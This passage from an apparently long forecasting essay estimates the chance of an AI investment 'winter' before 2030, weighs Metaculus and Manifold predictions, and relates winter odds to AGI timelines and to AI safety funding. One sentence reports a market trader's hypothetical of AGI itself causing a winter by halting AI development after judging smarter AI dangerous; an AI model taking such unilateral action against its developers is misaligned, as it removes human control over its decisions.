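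A probability of roughly 10% to 15% seems reasonable for annual corporate AI investment halving before 2030. This is slightly above the base rate because AI investment has come close to halving twice since 2014 and a few giant deals could inflate the peak. It is far below Ellen's figure, mainly because revenue has grown much faster than Ellen expected. A winter in the ordinary sense, with several years of scarce funding and fading interest, is less likely, at perhaps 5%.

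### How far to trust the community prediction

If the question's page turned up with a community prediction of 4% or 25%, that may not be a good reason to replace the estimate above, because the public record of Metaculus forecasters is mostly on other kinds of question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) explains that a success rate alone means little, because it depends on how hard the questions were, so the only fair test is to compare forecasters on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes such comparisons. Metaculus' best human forecasters beat AI systems by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments, which is good evidence that some people on the site are skilled. But a quarterly tournament mostly tests questions that resolve within months, and skill at those may not carry over to a question about 2029.

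Predictions for distant events can also be unstable. Metaculus' forecast date for the first general AI system, on a question with about 1,900 forecasters, moved more than two years earlier between copies of the site from June and July 2026. The change may have been justified, but it left the June figure out of date within weeks.

A median can also hide wide disagreement. On Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which had 44 forecasters, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%, so the more worried half must have averaged roughly 37%. A median of 5% on an AI winter could likewise come from general agreement, or from a group in which a large minority expected a crash. The forecast also depends on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict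 higher scores on AI tests. If these people are especially likely to answer AI questions, their errors on an AI winter would probably be in the same direction.

Critics also say that Metaculus rewards people for forecasting on as many questions as possible, so each question gets only a few minutes' thought. An AI winter question is particularly vulnerable because its answer could depend on a baseline or data source that is easily missed in the criteria, and nobody learns until 2030 whether checking was worth the effort. Still, quick forecasts aren't always bad. Someone who spent two minutes on the base rate in March 2025 would have given about 13% for a winter before 2030, while Ellen spent two hours listing factors and arrived at 70% for a crash that has not yet happened. Hasty forecasters probably do more harm by misreading the criteria than by misjudging AI.

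Outdated forecasts are a related problem. The probability should fall as the deadline approaches, but forecasts fall only when people update them. An 18% forecast entered in January 2023 and never updated is now about twice the base rate. The extra weight on recent forecasts corrects for this on a busy question, but on a quiet one the community prediction could stay too high because most forecasters have left.

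A related Metaculus question, linked from the page for Anthony's 2018 index, offers a partial check. On it, 74 forecasters predicted that total annual investment in AI companies would be $1.91 trillion in 2032 (in 2021 dollars), three times their forecast for 2025. People who believed that could hardly expect a winter lasting into the 2030s, but they could still expect a bad year or two before then, like 2022 and 2023.

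## What the forecast says about short AGI timelines

Short timelines are the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is likely within a few years, often by about 2030. People sometimes treat a coming AI winter as a reason not to worry about short timelines. Eden made this argument in a Twitter thread. Grunewald, who works on AI governance, accepted part of the logic. He wrote in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* that if a winter were about to begin, he would pretty much be out of a job, since there wouldn't be much left to govern.

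### How much a winter forecast limits AGI

Let W mean that a winter begins before 2030, and A that AGI arrives before 2030. If they can't both happen, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so

P(A) ≤ 1 − P(W)

The estimate of 10% to 15% for a halving of investment rules out few views about AGI timelines, because a 10% chance of winter still allows up to a 90% chance of AGI. If the chance of winter were 60%, the chance of AGI could be at most 40%, and many people who expect AGI soon would have to change their minds.

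The forecast is compatible even with some of the shortest published timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Someone who gives that a 65% chance would contradict themselves only if they also put the chance of a winter above 35%.

A low chance of winter doesn't make AGI likely either, because AI could keep growing without becoming AGI. In a 2025 debate on Bankless' *LIMITLESS*, for example, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicted that by 2030 AI would be automating most jobs gradually, task by task, without replacing workers on a large scale. He thinks businesses, laws and habits take decades to adapt to a new technology. His opponent, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research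 that year. Kokotajlo could also imagine the current wave "petering out" into a lot of useful apps, although he didn't expect it.

Share prices could be high even if AGI is not near. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* pointed out that new models could be extremely valuable without being able to do all human labour, for example by making workers more productive.

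Ruling out a winter does raise the chance of AGI somewhat. If the two exclude each other,

P(A | no winter) = P(A) / (1 − P(W))

Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance and a winter a 10% chance should raise AGI to 33% on learning that no winter will happen. If they had given a winter a 60% chance, the same news would raise AGI from 30% to 75%. The absence of a winter is therefore strong evidence for AGI only to people who thought a winter was likely.

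### Could both happen before 2030?

If a winter and AGI can both happen before 2030, the limit is looser:

P(A) ≤ 1 − P(W) + P(A and W)

If the chance of a winter is 60%, and AGI would arrive before 2030 in a quarter of those cases, the probability of AGI before 2030 can be at most 55%. The limit would be 40% if a winter ruled out AGI before 2030.

AI investment has fallen before while the technology improved, in 2022 and 2023. Todd (2024) noted in *AI stocks could crash* that Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022 and more than 50% in both 2018 and 2020. He thought slow adoption could cause another crash even if the models kept improving, and that a year in which AI revenue failed to double might be enough. A 50% fall in AI shares could lengthen his timelines by a couple of years. That could easily move AGI from 2029 to 2031, past the question's deadline, but such a delay would be a poor reason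 to stop preparing for AGI.

In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after GPT-5's release in 2025, Leicht explains that some investors could lose heavily even if AI does very well, because many of their bets conflict. If a few countries end up running AI for the whole world, the data centres that other governments are building for their own use will be poor investments. If the companies that develop models capture most of the revenue, startups that build products on top of those models will suffer. Leicht thinks a crash would hurt the leading labs less than most, partly because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres.

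This argument is persuasive for a crash that lasts a few months but weaker for a winter of several years, because a lab that can't raise money may be unable to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

A collapse could also follow AGI, especially if AGI is defined loosely. David Mathers, commenting on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), noted that Metaculus' definitions don't require AI to do anything inherently transformative, such as automating all labour. A system could meet such a definition in 2028 and still earn too little to prevent a slump in 2029.

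A collapse seems much less likely once AI can do all white-collar work, unless someone stops further development on purpose. On the Manifold market *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, a trader asked what would happen if AGI caused the winter because it recognised the danger of AI smarter than itself. The market's creator replied that this would count only if humans intended it.

### The Metaculus date for general AI

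The AI winter forecast can be compared with forecasts on another Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A Manifold market with the same title copies the question for its own traders and quotes some of the criteria, including that a single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send it text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine.

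According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the forecast date for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year, around the time GPT-4 came out. Later copies of the Metaculus site also show the date by which forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI. Spreading the probability evenly between that date and the median gives a rough chance of general AI before 2030.

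| Copy of the site | 25% chance by | Median | Rough chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | 48% |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | 30% |
| July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | 42% |

Adding the July figure to a 10% to 15% chance of a winter gives 52% to 57%. This leaves a 43% to 48% chance that neither happens, so the forecasts don't conflict. They would conflict only if the chance of a winter exceeded 58%.

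Searches up to early December 2026 found no date later than July's and no explanation from Metaculus for the change. But the median on Metaculus's separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier criteria, also moved earlier between the two copies, from June 2028 to September 2027. Forecasters were therefore probably reacting to AI progress in general, not to a clarification of one question.

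*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded in early July, discusses models that could complete software tasks that take a professional a full day, Anthropic's very fast revenue growth, and breakthroughs in mathematics. Wiblin found this evidence less decisive than it first looks because models still struggled with messy work such as running a real shop.

Individual forecasters had changed their minds earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that everyone it followed who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so good that a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using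 it for programming. They had expected slower progress in coding.

The Metaculus median hardly moved at first. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* lists a median of April 2033 for late February, only two months later than the June figure. The community may simply have caught up in July.

The July date is probably outdated too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

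METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues drew on this estimate in November, and now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. But they published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Forecasters expect AGI much later under a stricter definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May survey that defined AGI as a system that outperforms a very good professional at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a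 25% chance by 2039. Someone who holds that view already thinks AGI before 2030 is unlikely, and a winter forecast of 10% or even 60% would hardly change their mind.

### Spending and the 2030 deadline

Kokotajlo has another reason to think that AGI will come either by about 2030 or much later. In 2025 he argued that the largest training run of 2020 had cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million, and that costs had since risen roughly 300-fold. Another rise of that size would bring a single run to about $500 billion in 2030, more than he thought technology companies could afford. If AI hasn't radically changed the economy by then, he expects "a bit of an AI winter", or at least slower progress, and AGI could then take a long time.

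For comparison, $500 billion is 86% of all the corporate AI investment that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. Companies might find more money than Kokotajlo assumed, but his figures imply that costs rise about 3.2-fold a year, so doubling the largest affordable budget would postpone the limit by only seven months.

*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that funding can't keep up the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. If funding slows, the paper argues, repeating this decade's growth in the computing power used for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, would take until about 2050. Cheaper chips alone might increase the computing power of the largest training systems only about 2.2-fold every two years, compared with about 14-fold recently.

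Epoch AI has published arguments on both sides. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will expand in smaller steps, checking the returns before spending more, and that larger projects will take longer to finish. *AI 2030* concludes that computing power, investment and energy use will probably keep growing until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. Neither rules out a slowdown after 2030.

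*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If task length had been doubling every four months and the growth rate of computing power halved, task length would double every eight months instead. Slower growth in computing power would matter less if AI could speed up its own development through better software.

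But Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that AI can't cause runaway progress through software alone, while Lifland and colleagues think something close to such progress might start next year. The limit on spending could delay AGI by years if Whitfill and colleagues are right, but it may come too late to matter if Lifland and colleagues are.

Kokotajlo's argument also makes a constant yearly risk of winter unrealistic. Suppose AGI doesn't arrive, and the risk is 3% a year until the end of 2029 and 15% a year after that. The chance of a winter is then about 9% before the deadline and 35% in the following three years. These numbers are invented, but they show how the question could resolve as No just as a winter became most likely. People who think AGI is close and people who think companies will keep spending until they run out of money should both expect a low chance of a winter before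 2030.

### A winter before AGI, whatever the year

A question without a deadline separates these views better. Manifold has had a market on whether at least one more AI winter will happen before AGI. A copy from April 2025 shows the probability at 28%.

This example uses the base rate of 2.9% a year and assumes, for simplicity, that no winter can follow AGI. Someone certain that AGI will arrive at the end of 2028 should give about a 6% chance of a winter before 2030, and the same chance of one before AGI. Someone certain that it will arrive at the end of 2060 should give 8.5% for a winter before 2030 and 63% for one before AGI. Their answers to the Metaculus question differ by less than 3 percentage points, although their timelines are 32 years apart.

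The 28% can also be turned into a rough AGI date. If a winter and AGI have constant yearly rates w and a, then

P(winter first) = w / (w + a)

With w at 2.9%, a market price of 28% implies that a is about 7.5%, which gives an even chance of AGI within about nine years, or by 2034. On the same assumptions, a forecaster who answered a similar question in 2020 with 70% would have expected to wait more than 50 years for an even chance. But the conversion depends heavily on the rate of winters. If traders thought winters were twice as likely as the base rate suggests, the same 28% would imply AGI by about the end of 2029.

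### What a winter would mean for AI safety work

A winter without AGI could discredit people who had warned that AGI was near. In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd expected the public to see them as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and thought new AI policy would be harder to pass for some years. Funding for AI safety could run short at the same time, because many donors own shares in AI companies. Their other investments would probably fall too, so their wealth might halve. Todd's one consolation was that a crash would probably come as timelines were getting longer, so the danger might be receding.

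Leicht is less reassured, because he expects the leading labs to keep making progress after a crash. Governments would then be less interested in AI policy, even though they would still need it. He also expects a backlash against policies that promote AI, and thinks populist politicians would find it easier to dismiss serious claims about what AI can do.

Some of Todd's readers wanted donors to sell their AI shares, mainly because of the conflict of interest. Todd shared some of that concern but replied that selling wouldn't protect anyone's credibility and could cost donors more than 90% of their future returns if AI transformed the economy.

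Todd advised people to say publicly that a crash is possible and to avoid hyping what AI will do in the short term. Leicht, writing more than a year later, thought it was too late for that, because sceptics would quote any new caveat as proof that the bubble was bursting. He suggested that people who had tied their case to very fast progress should keep quiet after a crash and return when interest revived. That might suit a lobbyist, but it would be a bad policy for forecasters, who need to explain their misses if anyone is to trust their next predictions.
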